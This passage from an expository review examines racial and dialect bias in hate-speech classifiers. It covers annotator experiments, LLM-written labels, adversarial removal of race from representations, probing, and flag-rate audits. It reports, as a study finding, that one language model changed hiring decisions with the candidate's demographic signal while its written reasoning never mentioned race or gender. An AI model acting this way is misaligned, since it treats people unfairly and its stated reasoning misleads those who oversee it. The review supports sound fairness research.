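The 46.3% is the most striking number and needs the most care, because it comes from a small group of tweets, some of which were hate speech that the classifier gave the milder "offensive" label. The classifier was right about 94.3% of AAE tweets overall, so it got 5.7% wrong. If all of those errors were wrong "offensive" labels, tweets with another label would be 5.7 / 46.3, or 12%, of the AAE tweets. At least 88% of the AAE tweets in the test data must therefore have carried the "offensive" label.

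On the other hand, the measure takes the annotators' labels as correct, so the true rate of wrongful flags could be higher.

The gap by stated race is smaller, roughly 1.5 to 1, perhaps because many Black authors don't tweet in AAE. It is better evidence about race than the gap by dialect, but it still doesn't show how many of the tweets were harmless.

When Sap and colleagues tested Perspective in December 2018, its toxicity scores also correlated with AAE. The correlation was 0.31 in the Davidson dataset and 0.45 in the Founta dataset, but only 0.06 in a random sample from Blodgett and colleagues' collection. The much weaker correlation in ordinary tweets suggests that the larger ones result partly from how researchers select tweets for hate speech datasets.

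### Telling annotators about the dialect

Correlations like these fit all the explanations above, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment to isolate the annotators' part. They varied the information that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw alongside the same 1,351 tweets. The tweets came from the two datasets and had a mix of dialects and labels, and each received five ratings in every condition. In the control condition, 110 workers saw only the tweet. Another 143 also saw its estimated dialect, and 81 saw the tweet with a note on the author's likely race, which came from the same estimate. All the workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone.

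These are the percentages of ratings of AAE tweets:

| | Control | Told the dialect | Told the likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to you: yes | 26.9 | 23.2 | 18.0 |
| Offensive to you: no | 60.6 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Offensive to anyone: yes | 42.5 | 33.1 | 30.1 |
| Offensive to anyone: no | 32.3 | 44.1 | 41.4 |

(The remaining ratings were "maybe".)

Both kinds of information made workers significantly less likely to think that an AAE tweet could offend someone, but only the note about race significantly reduced how often the workers were offended themselves. The drop from 42.5% to 30.1% is a shift of about 0.54 in log-odds, not far below the 0.75 in the invented example. A difference this large in the labels is enough to change how a classifier treats borderline posts.

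It is less clear how much of the drop came from better understanding. The instructions in both conditions told workers that certain words, including the "-a" spelling of the n-word, "are considered harmless" in AAE or when Black people use them. Workers may have just done what the instructions implied. Sap and colleagues add that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may answer differently once race comes up, and that about three quarters of the workers were white. They also report the effect only for AAE tweets, so the information could have made workers more lenient about tweets in general.

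The paper probably overstates its statistical certainty too. Each worker rated about 50 to 80 tweets on average, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, which the paper's plain t-test doesn't account for. The experiment is good evidence that context changes labels, but weaker evidence about how many of the original labels were wrong.

Garg and colleagues say that details about a speaker may help annotators recognise harmless uses of offensive-looking words, but warn that these details may also trigger annotators' prejudices and lead them to mark the speaker's posts as hateful.

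### Who the annotators are

Because of that risk, it matters which annotators penalise AAE. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked Americans to rate posts and answer questions about their politics and beliefs. In one study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts, five of which were in AAE without vulgar words. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts, including 270 in AAE, some of them vulgar. The questions on racist beliefs came from an established scale of denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities.

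People with higher scores on that scale rated the AAE posts in the first study as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.09, which explains less than 1% of the variation in ratings. No belief or identity was significantly linked to how *offensive* people found these posts. By contrast, people with more racist beliefs rated openly anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51. In the second study, however, conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, and the gap in racism ratings was largest for posts that contained the "-a" spelling of the n-word.

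Sabadin and colleagues cite this work for the claim that annotators with more racist beliefs are more likely to rate AAE as toxic. The effect does run in that direction, but it is so small that screening out prejudiced annotators would probably change few labels on ordinary AAE posts. Screening would improve the labels on anti-Black posts far more, because prejudiced annotators miss abuse there. *Personas with Attitudes* (2024) simulated annotators by having language models play Black or conservative characters while rating posts, and also found only small and partly inconclusive shifts.

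The researchers expected Black and white annotators to differ in how offensive they found the AAE posts, but they found no significant difference. But only about 80 of the 641 participants were Black, so the result is still consistent with a difference of up to roughly a third of a standard deviation.

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, found a clearer difference between fluent AAE speakers and outsiders. Twelve annotators, three of them Black and fluent in AAE, labelled the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The outsiders' labels depended more on the n-word, with an average coefficient of 0.29 compared with 0.17 for the AAE speakers. The outsiders also saw more disgust in AAE than the AAE speakers did, but less anger. With only three AAE speakers, individual habits could explain much of this, and emotion labels are only indirectly relevant to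 toxicity labels.

Models showed a larger gap. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with little or no African American English (AAE) and in 60% of those with a lot of it. The two rates aren't entirely comparable, because only AAE speakers decided the correct labels for the second set, while all annotators contributed to the first.

### When a language model writes the labels

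Researchers and companies increasingly have language models label text in place of crowdworkers. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested whether this avoids the problem. He wrote 20 short messages in both SAE and AAE, keeping the content the same. He then had 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, label them repeatedly. Eighteen of the 19 labelled the AAE versions toxic more often, by 9 percentage points on average across all the models. All 19 labelled them angry more often, by 15 points on average.

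Because the pairs are matched, differences in topic, sampling or true base rates cannot explain the gap, whereas Sap and colleagues' correlations could not rule them out. The size of the gap is less certain, because there are only 20 pairs and Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a list of grammatical features, which may have given them more dialect features than real posts have. Still, the 9-point gap is close to the 12-point gap between the two error rates in the invented example. A classifier trained on such labels could inherit the penalty even if no human annotator had misjudged a post. Törnberg also warns that checking a model's labels against a small set of human ones is unlikely to reveal the bias, and if the human annotators share it, the biased labels would count as agreement.

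### What if the annotators were really offended?

The argument so far depends on many of the labels being mistakes, but the annotators may have reported their reactions accurately. Slurs and swear words do offend many readers, including Black readers, and a platform may reasonably want to spare them from seeing such posts. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) found that Black participants rated the same comments as significantly more offensive than every other racial group did. On this view, a classifier trained on white annotators' labels would flag too few posts.

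Other studies have mixed results. *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that non-Black annotators rated posts about Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did, though this concerns whom a post is about, not who wrote it. *Semantic Gradients Interactions in SSD* (2026) analysed a large hate speech corpus in which white and non-white annotators gave almost identical average scores (0.07 and 0.03, on a scale with a standard deviation of about 2.3). An annotator's race is evidently a poor guide to how easily they take offence in general, so pointing out that most annotators are white is not enough to dismiss the objection.

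The priming experiment partly answers this objection. When workers learned an author's likely race, the share of AAE ratings that reported personal offence fell by a third, from 26.9% to 18.0%. If the workers answered honestly, some of the offence in the control condition came from misreading the author. But two thirds of the reported offence remained, and the objection may well hold for those ratings.

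The question annotators answer matters at least as much. In the control condition, workers said in 26.9% of ratings that an AAE tweet offended them and in 42.5% that it could offend someone. That difference is larger than the one either kind of priming produced. Neither question asks whether the author was abusing anybody, so an honest answer to "could this offend someone?" can be a poor basis for deciding whether to remove a post.

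Even sincere labels wouldn't justify how the classifier uses them. An annotator who objects to a slur has given a reason to flag that post, and perhaps others that use the same word, but not to raise the score of a post that merely leaves out "is". In the worked example, the added 0.75 also applies to the 85% of harmless AAE posts that the annotators had correctly left alone.

When a targeted group has reclaimed a slur, its acceptability depends partly on who is speaking, so a post containing it may have no correct label. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) had six Black annotators label 100 posts containing the n-word. Their agreement was 0.06, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The group was small and came from a network of AI researchers, but with agreement that low, the majority label for such a post depends largely on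 who labelled it.

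## If a model encodes race, does it use it?

A classifier can encode an author's race without that information affecting its score. Researchers can test for encoding by trying to predict race from the numbers the classifier computes between receiving a text and producing a score. If they succeed, the classifier has encoded race, but they need a different kind of test to find out whether that information affects the score.

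Many text classifiers have two parts. An encoder turns a post x into a representation h(x), a list of numbers that summarises the post, and a classifier c computes the answer c(h(x)) from those numbers alone. An attacker is a separate model that researchers train afterwards to predict a protected attribute, such as race, from h(x) alone. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, say that an attribute has leaked if someone can train an attacker to predict it better than chance, and is guarded if nobody can.

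### Recovering race from models that had no use for it

Elazar and Goldberg trained small neural networks on two tasks unrelated to race. One network judged whether a tweet was positive or negative, with the correct answers taken from emoji that were then deleted from the text. The other judged whether a tweet had mentioned another user, with the mentions deleted. The main experiments used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for testing. Each combination of race and answer was equally common, so an author's race gave no clue to the answer, and an attacker guessing the author's race at random would be right 50% of the time.

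| | Sentiment model | Mention model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on its own task | 67.4% | 81.2% |
| Attacker's accuracy on race | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Attacker's accuracy after training on unbalanced data | 73.5% | 73.8% |
| Attacker's accuracy after adversarial training on balanced data | 56.0% | 63.1% |

A network trained to predict race directly from the tweets was right 83.9% of the time. The sentiment and mention models kept much of that information, presumably because words that help with these tasks also differ between the groups. Leakage rose when most of the tweets with one label came from one group, as would happen in a hate speech dataset with biased labels. The attackers in that test still used balanced data, so they couldn't predict race from sentiment alone.

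An attacker also recovered race from the representations of DeepMoji, a widely used encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emoji. Its accuracy was 84.7%, slightly better than that of the network trained to predict race.

All these percentages depend on labels from Blodgett and colleagues' dialect estimator, and Elazar and Goldberg kept only tweets to which it assigned a probability above 80%. The attackers would probably be less accurate at predicting the writers' actual race.

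### An adversary that seemed to succeed

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to remove the information with adversarial training. An adversary learns to predict race from the representation while training adjusts the encoder to make the adversary fail. With y as the correct answer and z as the race label, the adversary minimises its own loss L(adv(h(x)), z), while the encoder and classifier minimise

L(c(h(x)), y) − λL(adv(h(x)), z)

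where λ sets how much weight the adversary's failure receives.

The adversary's accuracy dropped to around 50% and stayed there, which is the usual measure of success. But when Elazar and Goldberg froze the sentiment encoder at a point where the adversary scored 49.0%, and trained a new attacker with the same architecture on the same data, the attacker reached 56.0%. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%. One likely reason is that the adversary has to keep adapting as the encoder changes during training, while an attacker is trained on a fixed one.

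Stronger adversaries helped only somewhat. Using five adversaries at once lowered the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%, but sentiment accuracy also fell, from 67.4% to 63.8%. With ten adversaries, or with λ set to 5, the network failed to learn the sentiment task. On the unbalanced data, the best result was an attacker accuracy of 58.6%.

To see what racial information had survived training, Elazar and Goldberg looked for tweets that at least nine of ten attackers classified correctly. These included "Naw im cool" and "Going over Bae house" from one group, and "I want to be tan again" from the other. The last tweet has no dialect grammar, so information about topic had leaked too. The tweets they found contained more rare words, and the researchers suspect that the encoder saw these words too seldom for training to remove their association with a group.

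Elazar later co-wrote a paper that casts doubt on part of this work. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments on gender and age, then applied the attackers to new collections of text. An attacker that identified gender with 56.8% accuracy in the original collection was only 50.9% accurate on tweets by 100 other people. Results were similar for most of the other new collections, which suggests that the attackers had learned accidental patterns in one sample.

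The objection is probably weaker for race, which Barrett and colleagues did not test. The gender and age data came from 436 people, while the race data came from a corpus of 2.8 million users and reflect a dialect whose features linguists have documented independently. But the 59.7% result comes from other tweets in the same corpus, so it doesn't show that the attacker would work on text from other sources.

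### What a guarded representation would guarantee

If no attacker can recover race from a representation, a classifier that uses only that representation must flag both groups equally often. Otherwise the flags themselves would give race away. Suppose a classifier flags 30% of AAE posts and 10% of SAE posts, and the two groups are the same size. An attacker could guess "AAE" for every flagged post and "SAE" for the rest. Its accuracy would be

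½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.90 = 0.60

In general, a gap of g percentage points in flag rates allows an attacker to reach at least 50 + g/2 percent accuracy. So if the best possible attacker reached only 56%, the gap could be at most 12 points. But it is hard to know whether an attacker is the best possible, since Elazar and Goldberg's adversary had failed to find racial information that was still there.

In an appendix, Elazar and Goldberg prove that a guarded classifier satisfies demographic parity. They also claim that in their balanced setting it satisfies equalised odds, but that proof has a gap. When half of each group's posts are violating, equal flag rates only mean that the false positive rate and the true positive rate (the share of violating posts flagged) have the same sum in both groups. The individual rates can differ:

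| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts flagged | 10% | 30% |
| Violating posts flagged | 70% | 50% |
| All posts flagged | 40% | 40% |

A classifier's representation could be a single number, 1 for the posts it flags and 0 for the others. If the number is 1 for 40% of each group's posts, no attacker can use it to tell the groups apart. The classifier could still wrongly flag group B's acceptable posts three times as often as group A's.

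An attacker that worked only on acceptable posts would detect this. Among those posts, the number is 1 for 10% of group A and 30% of group B, so the attacker could predict the group with 60% accuracy. Anyone worried about wrongful silencing should therefore measure leakage on acceptable posts separately, as well as on all posts.

### Encoding race without using it

A model can encode race without using it. Suppose it represents each post with two numbers: a, which measures how abusive the post is, and d, which is 1 for AAE and 0 for SAE. An attacker can always identify the dialect from d. But if the model flags a post only when a is above 0.5, it won't flag a harmless post for which a is 0.4 in either dialect.

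A classifier whose score is *a* gives both versions 0.4 and leaves them up. A classifier whose score is *a* + 0.2*d* gives the AAE version 0.6 and flags it. Leakage is 100% for both classifiers because they compute their scores from the same representation.

Using dialect can even make a classifier fairer. Suppose biased labels have raised a by 0.2 for AAE posts, so the harmless post has a = 0.6 in AAE and 0.4 in SAE. A classifier whose score is a − 0.2d cancels the error and leaves both versions up. If a developer deleted d to stop the leak, the classifier would score posts on a alone and flag the AAE version.

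### Does less leakage mean fairer results?

In *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, Shen, Han and colleagues (2022) compared leakage with errors in real models. They trained sentiment classifiers on DeepMoji's representations of tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus. They skewed the training data so that 80% of the happy tweets were in AAE and 80% of the sad ones were in SAE. This encouraged the classifiers to treat AAE as a sign of happiness. The test data had no such skew.

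The error gap in the table below is √[½(g₁² + g₂²)], where g₁ is the difference between the two groups' accuracy on happy tweets and g₂ is the difference on sad ones. It is zero only when equalised odds holds.

| Method | Error gap | Leakage |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 38.8 | 87.9% |
| Deleting directions that predict race (INLP) | 14.4 | 86.7% |
| Three adversaries | 9.6 | 78.8% |
| Changing how often training uses each group's tweets (FairBatch) | 9.4 | 88.4% |
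| Giving the model the race label (Gate) | 9.9 | 100.0% |
| Training the encoder to mix the groups together | 11.9 | 54.2% |

FairBatch cut the error gap by three quarters but did not change leakage. Gate behaved much like the classifier that subtracts 0.2d. It was given the race label directly, leaked it perfectly, and was among the fairest models. Shen and colleagues' own method, which mixes the groups, nearly removed race from the representation but had a slightly larger error gap than FairBatch and Gate.

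Across all the methods, the correlation between low leakage and fair results was 0.072. In a second experiment, which compared predictions of men's and women's professions from their biographies, it was −0.222. These figures are rough because the thousands of simulated points Shen and colleagues used came from only eight methods, so a moderate correlation could still exist. The comparison between individual methods is better evidence, and it is enough to refute the assumption that a developer has to remove race from a representation to get fair results.

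Researchers have also studied a related internal bias, how strongly a general-purpose language model associates groups with stereotypes. They found it loosely connected to the errors of systems built on the model. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) examined 19 models and found that measures of the two do not necessarily correlate, even after correcting for noisy test data and mismatched definitions. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue that the two can be entirely independent.

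The evidence is mixed. Shen and colleagues cite 2020 work by Jin and others in which reducing bias inside a pretrained model led to fairer results later. They also cite Steed and others, who argued in 2022 that bias in the data for the final task explains unfair results better than bias in the pretrained model does.

### Deleting information to see what changes

A more direct way to test for use is to change the encoded information and see whether the output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this for grammar in BERT. They trained probes, as attackers are usually called in language research, to predict grammatical properties from BERT's representations. They then deleted the directions the probes relied on and measured how well BERT still predicted words.

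A probe identified detailed parts of speech with 89.5% accuracy, and deleting that information cut BERT's accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56.5%, so the loss of part-of-speech information caused much of the drop. Another probe predicted with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for always giving the more common answer. Deleting this information did not reduce BERT's accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Across the six properties tested, how easily a probe could recover a property did not correlate significantly with how much deleting it reduced BERT's accuracy.

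The experiment covered only the last stage of BERT, and BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier stages. The deletion method, INLP, also has problems. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) found that two newer methods pass control tests that INLP fails. If INLP damages other information, it will make some properties look more important than they are. That weakens the result for parts of speech more than the result for phrases, because deleting phrase boundaries did no harm even with INLP.

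### Race directions in language models

Researchers have since run similar tests on race, mainly with language models that make hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave models real CVs with names typical of Black or white people. They located a race direction u in each open model by comparing its average internal state for the two groups on a separate set of invented scenarios. While the model was reading a CV, they replaced each internal state v with

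v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along the race direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Every candidate then had the same position along u, and the rest of the state stayed as it was. (They did the same for gender.)

Before the change, the open models' interview rates differed by race by up to 11 percentage points. Afterwards, the difference was always below 2.5 points. This is good evidence that the models had been using race, since the direction came from different data and the change barely affected how many candidates the models accepted overall. The bias favoured Black candidates, so a model that uses race does not necessarily favour the group people expect.

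Karvonen and Marks found less than 2 points of bias in the open models when they used a short, simple prompt and an instruction not to discriminate. The bias was larger when they added details about the employer, such as a description of Meta's company culture, although the CVs and names were the same. Information that has little effect on a model's decisions in one setting can evidently affect them more in another, so a simple test may miss bias. The models' written reasoning didn't reveal the bias either. Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 CVs when the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

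Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, had less success making a fix work across settings. They searched two small models for a "race subspace", a set of directions where swapping two applicants' values would have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. Averaging those values across races reduced bias in Google's Gemma 2B by 37% to 57%, but the method could fail when the prompt format changed. The subspace that worked best for Gemma had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, so it probably encoded much more than race. The results may differ from Karvonen and Marks's because the models were much smaller or because the method was different.

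A model may also encode a difference that rarely shows in its answers. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, found a direction in three open models that tracks how expert the user seems. Stating the user's race shifted the models along this direction but hardly changed the reading level of their answers. Pushing the smallest model along it raised the model's hiring rate from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing the other way lowered the rate to 24.8%. So the direction can affect decisions, but the experiment doesn't show that the much subtler shifts caused by race do. The smallest model also placed Black and white users above Hispanic and Asian ones, so the pattern was not a simple bias against Black users.

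These studies signalled race through names, colleges or explicit statements. Dialect is the more relevant signal for moderation, and *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested it in six open models. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". The researchers averaged the difference between each model's internal states for AAE and SAE versions of 7,000 tweets to get a dialect direction. Adding this direction back in at four layers moved the models towards continuing AAE in AAE, more effectively than instructions or further training did. This shows that the direction can influence which dialect a model favours when writing, but not that it influences a model's judgments about abuse.

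*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) is closer to moderation because it used toxic statements about minorities, along with medical notes, but it studied the race of people mentioned in a text. Reversing the effect of individual neurons that responded to racial terms changed some biased predictions. Much of the bias remained, which suggests that it was spread over many parts of the models. So if switching off a few neurons fails to remove a bias, that is weak evidence that the model isn't using race.

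### Testing a moderation classifier

None of these experiments tested whether a moderation classifier uses the dialect it encodes, but they do indicate how someone could find out. A leakage test alone is of little use for a classifier built on a modern language model, because it will almost always show that the model encodes dialect. For *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) trained probes on nine open models given reasoning problems in both AAE and SAE. Every probe identified the dialect with at least 99% accuracy, and accuracy stayed above 86% when Yang fed the models the text one character at a time. If every model leaks this much, a leakage test can't distinguish the models that penalise AAE from those that don't. The probes also detected only dialect, and Tonneau and colleagues found that models rarely infer from dialect that a user is Black.

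Low leakage would be more informative because it limits how much flag rates can differ between groups, but that limit holds only for the kind of posts tested. *Impossibility results for fair representations* (2021) proves that no representation can guarantee demographic parity for every population. An encoder that removes signs of dialect from 2013 tweets might leave them in slang from another platform or decade, so a platform would have to repeat the test on its own recent posts.

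High leakage is still a reason to investigate, particularly when developers reuse an encoder. A classifier that ignores dialect today could start using it if someone retrains its final layer on biased labels. Rewriting the policy in its prompt could have the same effect, if Karvonen and Marks's hiring results carry over to moderation.

The most direct check is a matched-pair test like Törnberg's, which needs no access to the model's internals. If changing only the dialect changes the score, the model is using dialect, regardless of the probe results. The main risk is that rewriting a post also changes its meaning. To address this, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* translated each AAE tweet into SAE and back, then restricted the comparison to natural-sounding examples whose original and back-translation received the same label. Gemma 3 gave the AAE and SAE versions different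 sentiment labels in 15.1% of all pairs and 13.4% of the restricted set, so faulty translation explains little of the difference.

However, comparing matched pairs won't detect a classifier that penalises Black authors for what they write about, because both versions of a post keep the same topic. To detect that, researchers have to compare error rates on posts that people actually wrote.

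## How much more often do classifiers flag Black authors?

In tests on real tweets, classifiers trained on the main research datasets usually flagged African American English (AAE) between 1.4 and 2.7 times as often as white-aligned English. Most of these tests counted every flag, including flags on posts that deserved them. The gap between Black and white authors is probably smaller than the gap between dialects, because many Black authors don't write in AAE. Nobody outside the platforms knows how large the gap between authors is in actual removals.

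### Flag rates in five datasets

Davidson and colleagues trained one classifier on each of five collections of labelled tweets: the Davidson and Founta datasets described above, a collection that Waseem and Hovy labelled for racism and sexism, a smaller one that feminist and anti-racist activists labelled for Waseem, and one that Golbeck and others labelled for harassment. The classifiers were simple logistic regressions on counts of words and short phrases. The results are now mainly useful as a measurement of the datasets.

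The team ran each classifier on tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' corpus. They counted a user as Black-aligned if the dialect estimator gave the Black vocabulary an average probability of at least 80% across the user's tweets, and applied the same rule for white-aligned users. This produced 1.1 million Black-aligned tweets and 14.5 million white-aligned ones.

| Training data | Label | Black-aligned | White-aligned | Ratio |
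|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

(The ratios come from unrounded figures. The table leaves out spam and two labels that the Waseem classifier almost never used.)

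Part of the gap comes from how often each group uses particular words. The n-word spelled with a final "-a" appeared in about 2.25% of Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of white-aligned ones, and the b-word in 1.7% and 0.5%. Davidson and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets containing one of these words. They concluded that the disparities mostly persisted but were generally smaller and sometimes reversed.

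For the Davidson and Founta classifiers, however, the remaining disparity was mainly in which label a tweet received. Among tweets with the "-a" spelling, the Davidson classifier labeled 57.8% of Black-aligned tweets hate speech and 41.8% offensive, compared with 64.5% and 34.7% of white-aligned tweets. It gave one of these two labels to more than 99% of tweets in each group, so a platform that hid everything with either label would hide nearly every tweet with this spelling, whether Black-aligned or white-aligned.

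Based on these figures, the two words could explain at most about a quarter of the overall gap. The Davidson classifier flagged 22.2% of Black-aligned tweets as hate speech or offensive, and 8.4% of white-aligned ones, a gap of 13.8 points. Even if it flagged every tweet with either word, the difference in how often the groups use the words would contribute at most 2.1 + 1.2 = 3.3 points. The rest must come from other swear words, harmless features of AAE or real differences in how often people broke the rules.

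### How many of the flags were mistakes?

Davidson and colleagues had no correct labels for the tweets they tested, so they measured flag rates and not false positive rates. If v is the share of a group's posts that break the rules, then

flag rate = v × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − v) × false positive rate

A classifier with the same error rates for both groups would still flag one group more often if a larger share of that group's tweets were offensive. For example, suppose a classifier catches 88% of offensive tweets and wrongly flags 3% of the others. It would produce the flagging rates in the table, 17.3% and 6.5%, if 16.8% of Black-aligned tweets and 4.1% of white-aligned ones were offensive. That difference is conceivable for a label that covers a lot of casual swearing.

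A difference in real abuse probably doesn't explain the gap. Founta and others estimated that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the kind of abuse. The Founta classifier flagged 28.9% of Black-aligned tweets and 14.1% of white-aligned tweets as hateful or abusive. If at most 3% of the tweets in each group deserved a flag, at least 25.9% of Black-aligned tweets were wrongly flagged, so their false positive rate was at least 26.7%. The rate for white-aligned tweets was at most 14.5%, even if every flag was wrong.

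For the two rates to be equal, at least 17% of Black-aligned tweets would have to be abusive. This strongly suggests that many of the extra flags were mistakes, but it doesn't prove it, because an average for all of Twitter may not hold for every community. Davidson and colleagues expected Black-aligned tweets to contain less racist speech, if there was any true difference, because white people often direct racism at Black people.

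### Swearing and grammar

Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, investigated which features of AAE cause the flags. They trained one BERT classifier on the Davidson dataset and another on the tweets from the Founta dataset that were still online. They ran both on 50,000 tweets that the dialect estimator had scored at 0.9 or higher for AAE. They then used software to replace the swear words in about 6,000 tweets with milder words of similar meaning, and ran the classifiers again.

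| Percentage of tweets flagged | Davidson: offensive | Davidson: hate speech | Founta: abusive | Founta: hateful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 AAE tweets | 28.5 | 0.9 | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| Tweets with swear words | 96.2 | 2.5 | 67.8 | 27.9 |
| The same tweets, reworded | 64.1 | 1.9 | 51.0 | 5.5 |

Swearing clearly matters, but the classifiers still flagged most of the reworded tweets. In a sample of 50 rewrites, only 78% fully succeeded, and the rest still contained swear words or had changed the tweet's meaning. Even if the classifiers flagged failed rewrites at the same rate as the original tweets, they would still have flagged about 57% (Davidson) and 45% (Founta) of the successful ones. Both classifiers flagged the rewrite "Nah you my man bruh", which is friendly and contains no profanity.

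Grammar seemed to make little difference. Harris and colleagues listed phrases typical of four kinds of AAE grammar, such as "they was", "he be" and "ain't", and checked whether tweets containing them were flagged more often. For the three kinds with enough examples, the "offensive" rate was between 27.9% and 28.7%, almost the same as for all the AAE tweets.

This result is weaker than it looks because every tweet in the comparison was already strongly AAE. A tweet without any listed phrase could still leave out "is" or spell words in ways typical of the dialect. The lists also included "wanna" and "gonna", which most Americans use, and plural forms of the n-word and b-word, which are not grammar. The test shows that a few constructions add little to how often classifiers flag tweets that already contain other signs of AAE. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't compare AAE grammar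 with its SAE equivalent. Törnberg made that comparison using matched pairs and found a penalty for AAE, though in language models.

### Race combined with gender

Some authors may face a larger penalty than the average for all AAE tweets suggests. In *Intersectional Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Datasets*, Kim, Ortiz and colleagues (2020) looked for this in the human labels of the Founta dataset, without testing a classifier. They estimated race with Blodgett and colleagues' model and gender with their own classifier.

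Tweets in Black-aligned language were up to 3.7 times as likely to be labeled "abusive," and gender made little difference. Tweets that seemed to come from Black men were up to 77% more likely to be labeled "hateful," while those that seemed to come from Black women were only slightly more likely than white-aligned tweets to get that label. Kim and colleagues connect this gender difference with media stereotypes of Black men as threatening.

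The gender classifier was right only about 70% of the time. Random mistakes would shrink any real difference to about 40% of its size, but these mistakes are unlikely to be random. A classifier that has learned to associate aggressive words with men will put more hostile tweets in the "male" group, whoever wrote them. Kim and colleagues warn that such errors could affect the result, and that it should not be taken at face value.

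*Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes* (2022) examined classifiers trained on three datasets and found bias against AAE tweets, tweets in masculine language and tweets that were both. It also found that balancing the training data by gender made the classifiers fairer. It too used AAE as a stand-in for race, so it doesn't settle whether Black men face a larger penalty than Black women.

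### Audits of widely used classifiers

Other audits tested classifiers that websites can use. For the test of toxic-bert described earlier, Ghimire chose tweets that the dialect estimator scored above 80% for either AAE or white-aligned language. He removed links, usernames and symbols but did not match the two sets by topic, meaning or amount of swearing.

Ghimire puts the ratio of average AAE to SAE scores at 1.8 for toxicity and 8.8 for "identity hate", which is meant to cover attacks on a group. The average identity-hate scores are only 0.046 for AAE tweets and 0.005 for SAE tweets, so a few tweets could produce the whole difference. If 4.5% of the AAE tweets contained a word that the model scored at 0.9, such as a reclaimed slur, and the rest scored the same as the SAE tweets, the AAE average would be about 0.046. The toxicity scores are just as skewed, with half of the AAE tweets scoring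 below roughly 0.05, far under their average of 0.279. A typical AAE tweet would therefore not be flagged.

In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Perspective, and products from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. They sent the services about five million queries drawn from four datasets. The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. They wrongly flagged content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people, as well as reclaimed slurs and counter-speech (replies that challenge hateful posts). OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

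This audit is better evidence about commercial moderation than any test of a research model, but it examines who a post discusses rather than who wrote it. The only model dates Hartmann and colleagues could find were from 2023, so the results may not apply to the current versions.

An earlier test, HateCheck, had milder results for Perspective. According to Hartmann and colleagues, it found that Perspective sometimes over-flagged content about particular groups, but not systematically. Perspective still handled reclaimed slurs and counter-speech poorly. HateCheck includes neither dialect nor implicit hate speech, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

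### What a threshold does to a gap in scores

Once a website applies a threshold, a modest gap in average scores can become a much larger gap in removals. Suppose that the log-odds of harmless posts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5, centred on −3 for SAE. For AAE the curve has the same shape but sits 0.75 higher, the size of the penalty in the earlier worked example. The average scores would be about 0.16 for AAE and 0.10 for SAE, a ratio of 1.7. The classifier would then wrongly flag these numbers out of every 100,000 harmless posts:

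| Threshold | AAE | SAE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,681 | 2,275 | 2.9 |
| 0.8 | 767 | 173 | 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 151 | 26 | 5.7 |

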